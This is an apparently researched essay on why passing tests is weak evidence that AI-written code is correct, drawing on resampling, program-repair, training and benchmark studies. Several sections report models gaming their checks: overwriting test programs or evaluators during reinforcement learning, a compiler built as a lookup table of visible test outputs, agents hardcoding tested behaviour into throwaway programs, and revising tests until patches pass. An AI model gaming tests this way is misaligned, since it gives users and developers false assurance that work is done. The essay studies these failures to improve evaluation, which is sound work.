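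These attacks measure what a suite would accept, but models trying to solve the task may rarely submit such patches. For DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models screened the differences, and a stricter review then confirmed only 12 patches (0.9%) as errors. *TestJack*, the auditing method that looks for unmet requirements, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark.

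The two studies used different models and attempts, so some disagreement is expected, but their rules for confirming an error probably matter more. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if every review agrees, which makes 0.9% a lower bound. *TestJack* relies on new tests that the reference solution passes, and the 42-character test for pytest would also have met that condition.

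## What optimising against the tests does to a pass

How much a user can trust a passing program depends partly on how it was produced. Suppose one model writes a single program, which passes, and another writes up to a hundred and returns the first that passes. Each model's user sees a passing program, but the second user usually has more reason to doubt it, even if neither model tried to beat the tests.

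### The first program that passes

Suppose a model makes independent attempts at one task until a program passes. On each attempt it writes a correct program, which passes, with probability s, and a wrong program that also passes with probability w. All other attempts fail. For the model to succeed honestly on attempt k, the first k − 1 attempts must fail and attempt k must be correct, which has probability

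(1 − s − w)ᵏ⁻¹ × s

Adding this up over every possible k gives

P(the first accepted program is correct) = s / (s + w)

The formula no longer depends on the number of attempts, so the figures from the earlier example give 0.88, the same as for a single attempt. On one task, retries make a pass more likely without making it less reliable. On ImpossibleBench's altered tests, s is zero, so retries can produce only false passes.

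The results differ for a collection of tasks, because the tasks that need many attempts are not a random sample. For example, a set of 1,000 tasks might be half easy (s = 0.6, w = 0.02) and half hard (s = 0.01, w = 0.05). The model stops when a program passes or it reaches the attempt limit.

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct | Wrong | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
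|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 305 | 35 | 90% |
| 2 | 486 | 424 | 62 | 87% |
| 5 | 629 | 502 | 127 | 80% |
| 20 | 855 | 543 | 312 | 64% |
| 100 | 999 | 567 | 432 | 57% |

When the model gets one attempt per task, only 30 of the 340 accepted programs come from hard tasks. When the same model gets up to 100 attempts, half of the accepted programs come from hard tasks, and five out of six of those are wrong.

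The number of attempts a program took to pass is therefore also evidence of whether it is correct. In this collection, the probability that a passing program is correct is 0.90 if it passes on the first attempt, 0.34 on the fifth, and 0.17 on the twentieth. A task that takes twenty attempts is almost certainly a hard one.

More attempts still produce more correct programs, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to allow two attempts in this example, and with five the total harm slightly exceeds the total good.

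### Resampling on real exercises

Real models show the same pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by making more attempts. The researchers ran models up to GPT-4o on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of exercises. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct.

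The difficulty of the exercises was strongly bimodal, as in the example. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts. Later attempts went to the remaining exercises, which produced more false passes, so the false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though they ignored the cost of computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model.

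Weaker models also had more false passes among their accepted programs, which limits how much retries can help them. As the number of attempts grows, the share of correct programs approaches the average of s / (s + w) over the tasks, which is 57% in the example. A stronger model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would do better without any tests.

The false-pass rate rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They judged correctness by the larger test suites, so some programs for HumanEval/149 counted as false passes for raising an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty one. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the exercises often leave such cases ambiguous, so some of these programs are probably acceptable. They expected ambiguity to affect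 weak and strong models equally but did not test this.

### Program repair before language models

Researchers in automated program repair had met the problem a decade earlier. Their tools took a faulty program and its test suite, generated many small patches, and accepted any patch that made the program pass every test. GenProg, one of the best known, creates variants of a program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. It favours the variants that pass the most tests and combines them into new ones.

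Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Because of errors in the experiments, most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even on the tests they had reportedly passed. Wu and colleagues add that some of the test scripts used weak substitutes for checking the output, and that when the tools repaired PHP, the patched interpreter was used in judging its own tests.

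The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. If a test fails because a feature crashes, and no other test uses that feature, removing it can make the whole suite pass. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the three more elaborate tools.

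In terms of the formula, these tools had a very small s and a much larger w. The earlier example of two tools with far more wrong passing patches than correct ones comes from an analysis by Fan Long and Martin Rinard. They also found that a larger set of possible patches could lead to fewer correct repairs when a tool stopped at an early patch that passed, because it could reach a wrong one first.

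*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested automatically repaired programs on a second test suite that the repair tools never used. The study collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six small assignments in a beginners' C course. Each assignment had one suite written by the instructor from the specification and another generated by a tool to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. When GenProg and a similar tool repaired programs until they passed the instructor's tests, the median patched program passed only 75% of the generated tests. Passing the tests that guided the work while failing other tests of the same task is called *test overfitting*.

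Patches overfitted more when the researchers gave the tools only part of the instructor's suite. The patches also did much worse when the generated tests guided the repair and the instructor's suite evaluated it, even though the generated tests covered every branch. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix it.

The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. Students never saw the tests and learned only how many their submitted programs had passed. People can evidently fit a program to a test suite from that count alone, so overfitting isn't limited to machines or to people who can read the tests.

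Overfitting to the tests is still an unsolved problem in program repair. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested six tools meant to separate correct patches from overfitted ones. Picking patches at random did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the tool. One reason is that repair tools usually give a developer only a few patches to read, so a filter saves little work and can discard the correct one.

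### Revising a patch until its test passes

Coding agents rarely make independent attempts. They read a test failure and change the program in response, which could help them understand the task or help them pass that particular test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study first released in November 2025, examined this on 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

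For each task, one existing system wrote a patch from the issue and another wrote a test from the same issue. If the patch passed that test, the procedure stopped. Otherwise the model received the test, the error messages and other details, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and changed that one. This repeated for at most 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests, which had stayed hidden.

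| Model | When the patch passed the generated test | Patches | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At once | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| GPT-4o | At once | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 22 | 13 (59%) |

With only 22 patches, Claude's true failure rate after revision could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 80%. Even the low end is above the range of about 17% to 28% for patches that passed on the first attempt, and GPT-4o shows the same pattern. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

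The cause of IBM's gap is harder to establish. The revised patches all come from the 220 tasks on which Claude's first patch failed the generated test, and these tasks are probably harder on average. In the collection of easy and hard tasks, the share of correct programs falls from 90% on the first attempt to 34% on the fifth, even though the model learns nothing from its failures. Harder tasks alone could therefore produce a gap like IBM's.

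In another of the study's experiments, the researchers hid the generated test and the extra details, and told Claude little more than that the patch had not yet passed. Of the 14 patches that eventually passed, 8 (57%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 11 of 16 (69%) failed. These rates are close to those with the test visible, so reading the test does not seem to be the main reason late passes are unreliable. These numbers are also small, and a proper comparison would need fresh patches for the same tasks, written without any feedback.

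Harder tasks cannot explain all the damage, because two correct patches became wrong during revision. Both had failed the generated test, and the model changed working code to make it pass. One of the eight successful revisions had also started from a correct patch, so revising up to 220 patches produced a net gain of only five solved tasks. In 4 of the 22 cases, the model reached a pass partly or wholly by changing the test.

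A Django issue shows what late passes can look like. Django's administration pages display stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks, when a field is read-only. The first patch failed the generated test, which checked the one value mentioned in the issue. The revised patch passed by converting the value to JSON text directly and showing the "empty" placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The hidden tests include a value that cannot be converted, and require Django to show it as it is. The issue doesn't mention such values, so the patch arguably meets the specification as written, but few users would want a page that presents existing data as missing.

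Ahmed and colleagues did not try to separate weak patches from faulty tests, so a patch that failed the hidden tests is not necessarily wrong. Even when the researchers let Claude revise against the benchmark's real tests for the issue, 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests broke something else and failed the regression tests. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194.

### Training on weak tests

Revision and retries affect one program at a time, while training changes the model that writes all of them. The formula can be used to estimate what happens if training only makes accepted programs more common, in their existing proportions. On one of the hard tasks, 1% of attempts are correct and 5% are false passes. After enough training, the model would pass every time, raising its reward from 0.06 to 1. It would be correct 17% of the time, up from 1%, but five out of six passes would still be false.

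In July 2026 Zhang ran an experiment that Rajan's audit of training environments had called for. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks under two conditions that differed only in the tests that set the reward. One used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used the much larger EvalPlus suites. Each condition had five runs of 400 training steps. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main predictions and how large a difference would count as harm.

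The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the model trained on the larger suites. Zhang then scored both models with the larger suites on 292 held-out tasks. The model trained on the original tests did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The preregistered limit for harm was 1.5 points. Both models had improved by about two points over the untrained one. A developer who watched the reward would have overestimated the model's performance by several points, but training on the weaker tests did not make it measurably worse at programming than training on the stronger ones.

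Training on weak tests rewards real errors. About 15% of the attempts that earned a reward from the original tests failed the larger suite, and about half of those were actually wrong. The estimate of this share started at 69% and fell as the audit found more cases where the larger suite was at fault, for example because it used invalid inputs or rejected correct code. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

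Zhang argues that training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. About 15% of rewarded attempts were false passes throughout training. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models on the 11 tasks with the most persistent false passes. On 9 of them, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. On the task with the most false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. A search for typical signs of cheating found none.

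The training method helps explain this. At each step the model writes eight programs for a task, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a correct program and a false pass appear in the same group, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor either. It favors wrong code alone only when every passing program in the group is a false pass, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any pass.

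The experiment was small, and Zhang limits the claims to that scale. A longer run of 800 steps on the two other models also showed no growth in the share of false passes, though for one of them the result could not rule out a rise of a few points. The results also hint at harm where the tests were weakest. On 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the model trained on the larger suites ended 1.6 points ahead, but five tasks accounted for most of that, and with another model the difference went the other way.

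Weak tests are not safe even if the selection reading is right. The model's performance rose by only about two points, so training had moved it only a little way towards passing every time. Further training could produce more passes on hard tasks, where the ratio of correct to incorrect passes is already worst, even if the model learned no new way to cheat.

### When exploitation grows

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, published up to September 2026, and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one case, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions scored 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% for a model trained without errors. But false passes that the model can learn to trigger can stop progress altogether or destroy the ability that the training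 was meant to improve.

The clearest case in their review is an experiment on arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, who altered a checker so that it wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". After training, 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this loss of accuracy. The loss depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

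A search can quickly find faults in a checker. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers, including one for mathematics that accepted an answer if the first number anywhere in it was right. A simple search over answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with this checker, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers. When the search used the stricter checker as the reward, the average reward and the acceptance rate were both 76%. Ray also tested an optimiser that could only change how often it chose each template from a fixed set. Under the faulty checkers, it also kept a high reward with few correct answers, so an optimiser can exploit a faulty checker through selection alone.

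*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. The cases closest to software testing are those in which the model can change whatever judges it. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, where models could overwrite the test program, two of eight learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The researchers also trained six models beforehand on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Wu and Tang found that by the end of training a small model overwrote its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

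Gupta and Joshi place Zhang's result among errors that the model cannot exploit, which is not quite right, since the model collected reward for wrong programs throughout training. A better explanation may be that the false passes had nothing in common. A wrong program that passes the three tests of one MBPP task is useless on the next, so rewarding it teaches nothing general. Overwriting the evaluator works on every task, so each success makes the same behavior more likely everywhere, and w can grow from almost nothing until it exceeds s. If that is right, a test suite with many unrelated gaps is less dangerous as a training reward than one with the same gap in every task, even if both let through the same number of wrong programs.

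Neither result carries over directly to the strongest coding agents. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and none trained an agent on long tasks. SpecBench tested agents on much longer programs and found that the gap between visible and hidden tests grew with program size, but it measured agents that searched for a passing program and did not train them.

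Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers measure a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and report a more trusted reward beside the one the model receives. Developers have to make the comparison task by task, because in the collection of easy and hard tasks, more attempts raised the overall share of false passes from 10% to 43% even though the proportions on each task stayed the same. Only a rise within tasks would suggest that a model is learning to exploit the tests, and Zhang found almost no such rise.

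## Tests hidden from the model

Developers who suspect that a program passes only the tests used to develop it often run hidden tests once at the end. It isn't obvious why passing a test should be better evidence when the model hasn't seen the test. The same program returns [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3] whether or not the model had seen that test, and its output for every other list is also the same.

A model that can see a test on the list [3, 1, 3] can add that list to a lookup table and pass. If the test is hidden, the model has no reason to include the list, so a lookup program will almost certainly fail. Hiding the test therefore lowers the false-pass rate, even though any given program would get the same result either way.

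In the earlier collection of easy and hard tasks, a model with up to 100 attempts per task produced 999 accepted programs, of which 567 were correct. Running the same tests again would not help, because all 999 would pass. If the developers instead ran a hidden suite that 95% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones passed, 539 correct programs and 86 wrong ones would remain, raising the share of correct programs from 57% to 86%. The gain would be much smaller if the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

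Hidden tests can also support a conclusion without a uniformity hypothesis. Suppose someone picks 93 inputs at random from those that users will enter, and the program is right on all of them. If it were wrong on more than about 3.2% of users' inputs, the chance of this result would be below 5%. This holds for any program, provided that the 93 inputs had no influence on it. If the model saw them, a lookup program could pass all 93 and be wrong on every other input.

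### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about the same puzzle. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén defines a hypothesis as *accommodating* data if it fits them and was designed to, and as *predicting* data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, but it often counts as a prediction of the theory because Einstein apparently didn't use it to build the theory.

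*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that such definitions need translating before they apply to machine-learning models. The translation is fairly easy for programs, where the program is the hypothesis and the test results are the data. A program accommodates the results of the visible tests that guided its writing and predicts the results of the hidden tests.

*Predictivism* is the view that prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly than accommodation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes a strong version, in which prediction is better in itself, from a weak one, in which successful prediction is a symptom of something else that matters. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have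 other grounds for it, and that those grounds make it more credible. Strong predictivism has little appeal for software, since passing a hidden test doesn't make a correct program more correct, but a tester needs only the weak version.

The philosopher Patrick Maher imagines two people predicting the last of 100 coin tosses. One watches the first 99, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. The other predicts all 100 tosses in advance, and the first 99 predictions come true. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that the predictor must have a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite known results.

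Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Now the two people seem equally trustworthy about the hundredth toss, because both can see the pattern. Lange concludes that prediction matters when a hypothesis might be an *arbitrary conjunction*, a string of unrelated claims in which evidence for one is no evidence for the rest. The lookup program is such a conjunction, since its entry for [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] has no bearing on [3, 1, 3], while the sorting program is a single rule. A reader who can see this from the code learns little more from knowing that some tests were hidden.

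Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting. Measurements contain random errors, and a curve that passes through every point follows the errors as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If nobody knows what either theory contains, Penny's success is a reason to prefer hers. If both propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. And if the theories differ but we can score them directly, the score replaces the history. Their score comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

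score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so a closer fit raises the score and greater flexibility lowers it. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it lacks a guard against overfitting.

Some accommodation in software is harmless. If a leap-year function accepts only the years 1900 to 2100, a table built from all 201 correct answers is correct. In a similar example from Mayo, someone computes a class's average exam score from the scores themselves. Their claim about the average is built to fit the data, but it could hardly fit them if it were false.

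Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, reply that Akaike's formula can't fully replace prediction. The formula rests on assumptions that it can't be used to check, and a modeller can make a flexible curve look simple by fixing most of its parameters beforehand. Successful prediction gives some assurance that the formula is working, and it also helps where no formula applies.

Programs are mostly in the second category, because there is no agreed way to count a program's adjustable parameters, and length can mislead. The agent that built the table-based compiler had run the visible test programs through GCC, a widely used C compiler, and stored the outputs in 2,900 lines of code. An earlier draft from the same search was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Judged by length, the table-based version was simpler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, while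 the genuine compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table-based version because it had access only to the visible scores.

Dellsén argues that accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit existing data, has an advantage too, because nobody had a motive to doctor the data in the hypothesis's favour. A scientist who wants a prediction to succeed may be tempted to manipulate the result. A similar problem can arise in software without any dishonesty. A test can be shaped to suit a program only if it is written after the program, but this can happen even if the program's author never sees the test.

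### Three kinds of independence

In November 2026 Wu and colleagues published a framework for recording the evidence behind a claim that a patch is correct. An evaluator notes where the tests came from and who could see them, which behaviors they sample, where the expected answers came from, whether the tests ran properly, and how people settled disputed verdicts. The team applied it to 33 studies. The record describes the evidence without combining it into a score, so strong evidence under one heading doesn't make up for a weakness under another. Nobody has measured how often two people would fill in the record the same way.

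Wu and colleagues object to calling a check just "independent", because a test can be independent of a program in several ways. *Procedural independence* means that the tests played no part in choosing the program, so keeping the test files secret is not enough to guarantee it. In the example of the 999 programs, developers who sent the failing programs back until those programs passed the hidden suite would turn it into a second visible suite.

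*Interpretive independence* means that the test author did not share the model's misreading of the task. *Independence from training* means that the model was not trained on the tests or the solution. Wu and colleagues distinguish this last condition from overfitting, because a new task can have weak tests, and the model may have memorised the solution to a task with thorough tests.

| How the final tests came about | Procedural independence | Interpretive independence | Independence from training |
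|---|---|---|---|
| The same model writes new tests from the same text, and they run once | yes | no | yes |
| An engineer writes new tests, and the model retries until they pass | no | yes | yes |
| Developers take tests from an old public suite and run them once | yes | yes | doubtful |
| An engineer writes new tests, and they run once | yes | yes | yes |

The check in the top row can look better than it is. Suppose again that the user wants ascending order but hasn't said so, and that a model writes the order-keeping program. A second copy of the model, which never sees the program, writes ten hidden tests from the same task text. It also assumes the original order, so one of its tests requires [3, 1] for [3, 1, 3]. The program passes all ten. Nothing has leaked, and the pass is good evidence that the program isn't the lookup or adjacent-only one, but it is no evidence that the user will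 get the order they want.

Having a different model write the tests may not help much. In Haing and colleagues' experiment, models from two companies violated the unstated intent on largely the same problems. Wu and colleagues consider a different model name a weak sign of independence, because models may share training sources and interpretations. They suggest looking for cases where the two models disagree. Even a test author who disagrees with the model helps the user only if that author is more likely than chance to read the task as the user does, as the earlier calculation with two readings showed.

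The dependence is worse when the test author has seen the program, as in Hamidi and colleagues' study. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) also reports that tests generated after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests generated independently.

Code that passes an agent's own tests may do only slightly better on hidden tests than code that fails them. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a program in stages and grades each stage with hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage, the average pass rate on the hidden tests for the new feature was 52.9% when the attempt ended with the agent's own tests passing and 47.9% when it ended with them failing. Some of the agents' tests checked the requested behavior but contained the wrong expected answer.

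Hiding tests also has a drawback when the specification is ill-defined, because a visible test can resolve what the text leaves open. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests in one code repository, building either on their own earlier work or on a human's. The repository included the human-written tests from earlier requests in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Seeing these tests raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean data, and the gain was the same whether agents built on their own work or a human's. The tests protected existing features and also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on. So a lower score with hidden tests can reflect missing information as well as a lack of overfitting.

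### Visible and hidden scores in SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues built *SpecBench* to measure how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a complete system from a specification. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average a task has 59 visible tests, which mostly exercise one feature at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables and group rows by a value, and a hidden test may need all three in a single query. The measure is

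gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent that used several other models, all of which have newer successors. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored an average of 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three search strategies.

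Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks involve difficult interactions between features, and some large ones divide into separate parts.

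Stronger models, as measured by a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but they still had some. Visible scores were nearly the same for strong and weak models, so those scores alone would have given a customer almost no basis for choosing between them.

More search didn't reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden test scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the worst gaps often widened as the search continued. However, a program can improve while its gap widens. If it goes from passing 50% of the visible tests and 40% of the hidden ones to 100% and 70%, its gap grows from 10 points to 30 even though both scores rise. Some compilers in the study passed no tests at all, which gave them a gap of zero. The hidden score is therefore a better guide to quality than the gap.

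Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the agents tests that combined features. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth 9 points. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could have built the combinations but had no signal to do so, but not one that finds them too hard.

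### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". The name is accurate only if the specification already implies everything the hidden tests check, so that a genuine solution would pass both suites. Their reference solutions do pass both, but that doesn't prove that the specification implies every check, as the pytest patch with its unstated 42-character limit showed.

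Checking the premise means tracing individual failures back to the specification, which *FeatureArc* did for 60 stages of its own benchmark. The first expectation that the agent's program failed to meet was stated outright in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the code the agent had started with in the other 14. Most of these failures were therefore real misses, but an agent that relied on the text alone would have been right to be unsure about nearly a quarter of them.

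SpecBench's C compiler task fits the premise less well than the database example does. Of its 299 hidden tests, 88 combine features and 150 come from the torture suite, a public collection of difficult C programs used to test GCC. The other 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and control flow, and an agent could not learn from any combination of these that it should reject invalid programs. The 61 tests may well be fair, since C has rules against such programs, but an agent would have to get those rules from the specification or from what it already knows about C.

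Zhao and colleagues also ran these tests on a compiler from outside SpecBench, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had worked against the torture suite, which contains only valid programs, so the gap does show that what a suite fails to test can become a flaw in the program. It can't show that the compiler exploited SpecBench's visible tests, because nobody had optimised the compiler against them. The 150 tests from the torture suite weren't really hidden for this compiler, so its hidden score is probably too high.

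Even where the premise holds, the gap alone doesn't show what caused it. Suppose an honest programmer writes a database in a hurry, and each feature works alone but has an 80% chance of working in combination with others. The program passes every visible test. If the failures are independent, a hidden test that needs three features has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of passing, and one that needs six has about a 26% chance. The gap is large and grows with the number of interacting features, even though the programmer never tried to exploit the tests. A lookup table produces a similar gap for a different reason.

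Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written separate handlers for separate features with no shared record of tables and columns. One database built this way passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. They acknowledge that this agent wasn't hacking deliberately and attribute the result to optimising one feature at a time. That may be right, but an agent that never saw a test might have written the same handlers.

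*Building to the Test* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations because it compares agents that worked with and without the tests. The agents had to build a software library, which is code for other programs to use. Without the tests, they built too little of the library. Agents that had the tests while working bypassed the task. They passed by writing the tested behavior directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or missing.

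Another control is to measure how large a gap a sound design would have between its visible and hidden scores. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, notes that hidden cases may be harder than the visible ones, deliberately different, or scored differently. For a task of designing a multistorey concrete building, it compared the agents' gap with that of the best-known designs. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on the reward scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187), and about half of the excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. SpecBench can't use this control because its reference solutions pass every test, so their gap is always zero.

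*OWE-Bench* also describes agents' mistakes on the seven tasks where visible scores predicted hidden scores least well. One agent sped up individual practice programs instead of improving the language interpreter that runs them. Another stopped about an hour early without trying larger workloads. In five of the seven tasks, the agent's main fault was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones. Some of these failures are overfitting and some are ordinary carelessness. The difference may not matter to a user deciding whether to trust a program, but it matters to a developer, because the remedy for an exploit is a test that the agent can't reach, while the remedy for an unfinished program is more work or a better model.

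### What remains untested

A hidden suite still contains a finite number of tests that someone chose. The statistical argument about 93 random inputs applies only to the kind of use those inputs were sampled from, and most suites aren't random samples. *SWE-Gate* (2026) grades patches with ordinary functional tests and with a second suite that checks further constraints. Of the 644 patches from four models that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second suite. Hiding the functional tests more carefully would not have exposed those failures, because the functional tests didn't check the constraints.

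Programs can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones that check the same kind of requirement. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones. For example, a program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses with many subdomains or encoded punctuation. In one set of 55 cases, all the programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised nothing, but five failed the hidden tests. A second hidden suite covering other attacks might have caught more.

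Hiding tests from the model does not clarify an ill-defined specification. Hidden tests rule out a memorised answer, so a pass is stronger evidence that the program follows the test author's reading, but not that the user shares that reading. A model that chose another reading the specification allows also cannot anticipate that it will fail.

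## Tests that demand what the specification does not say

The new tests that GPT-5 wrote for SWE-bench tasks sometimes required incidental details of the gold patch, such as the 42-character limit in the pytest task. The benchmark's original tests can do the same, because programmers wrote them to confirm that one particular fix worked. These tests can require that fix's function names, error message wording or return values for bad input. A model that reads only the issue and the old code can solve the reported problem and still fail because it chose differently on one of these details.

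OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before merging it, so the final code and tests may no longer match the issue that started the discussion.

### A missing name and two missing issues

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter declared as a string, the user wanted to see "a : String" in the diagram. The pull request that fixed this added a helper function named get_annotation, and its tests import that function by name, but the user's report doesn't mention the name. A patch that draws the right diagrams but gives its helper another name fails, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in that file.

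The issue is reasonable, because a user who wants better diagrams has no reason to name the tool's internal functions. The mistake is using the pull request's tests to grade other people's fixes.

The other example comes from the algebra package SymPy, whose function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed a solution when p divides a. For a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, it didn't return 0, which is a solution because 0 and 289 are both divisible by 17. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and added support for composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). SWE-bench took the task's text only from the issue about the missing solution, but took its tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing solution correctly and then failed the tests for the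 other changes.

OpenAI calls tests like pylint's *narrow* because they accept only one implementation of the fix, and tests like SymPy's *wide* because they check more than the description covers. Nothing in the SymPy description indicates that the task includes composite moduli.

Sometimes the tests require something other than what the issue requests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe another pylint issue, whose author wanted the tool to stop storing data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a published convention that puts such data in .local/share. The test requires the cache folder instead. A patch that used .local/share failed, and none of the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified solved the task.

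### How common such tests are

The pylint and SymPy examples come from the audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI ran its older model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests accounted for 35.5% of the 138 tasks, wide tests for 18.8% and other faults for 5.1%.

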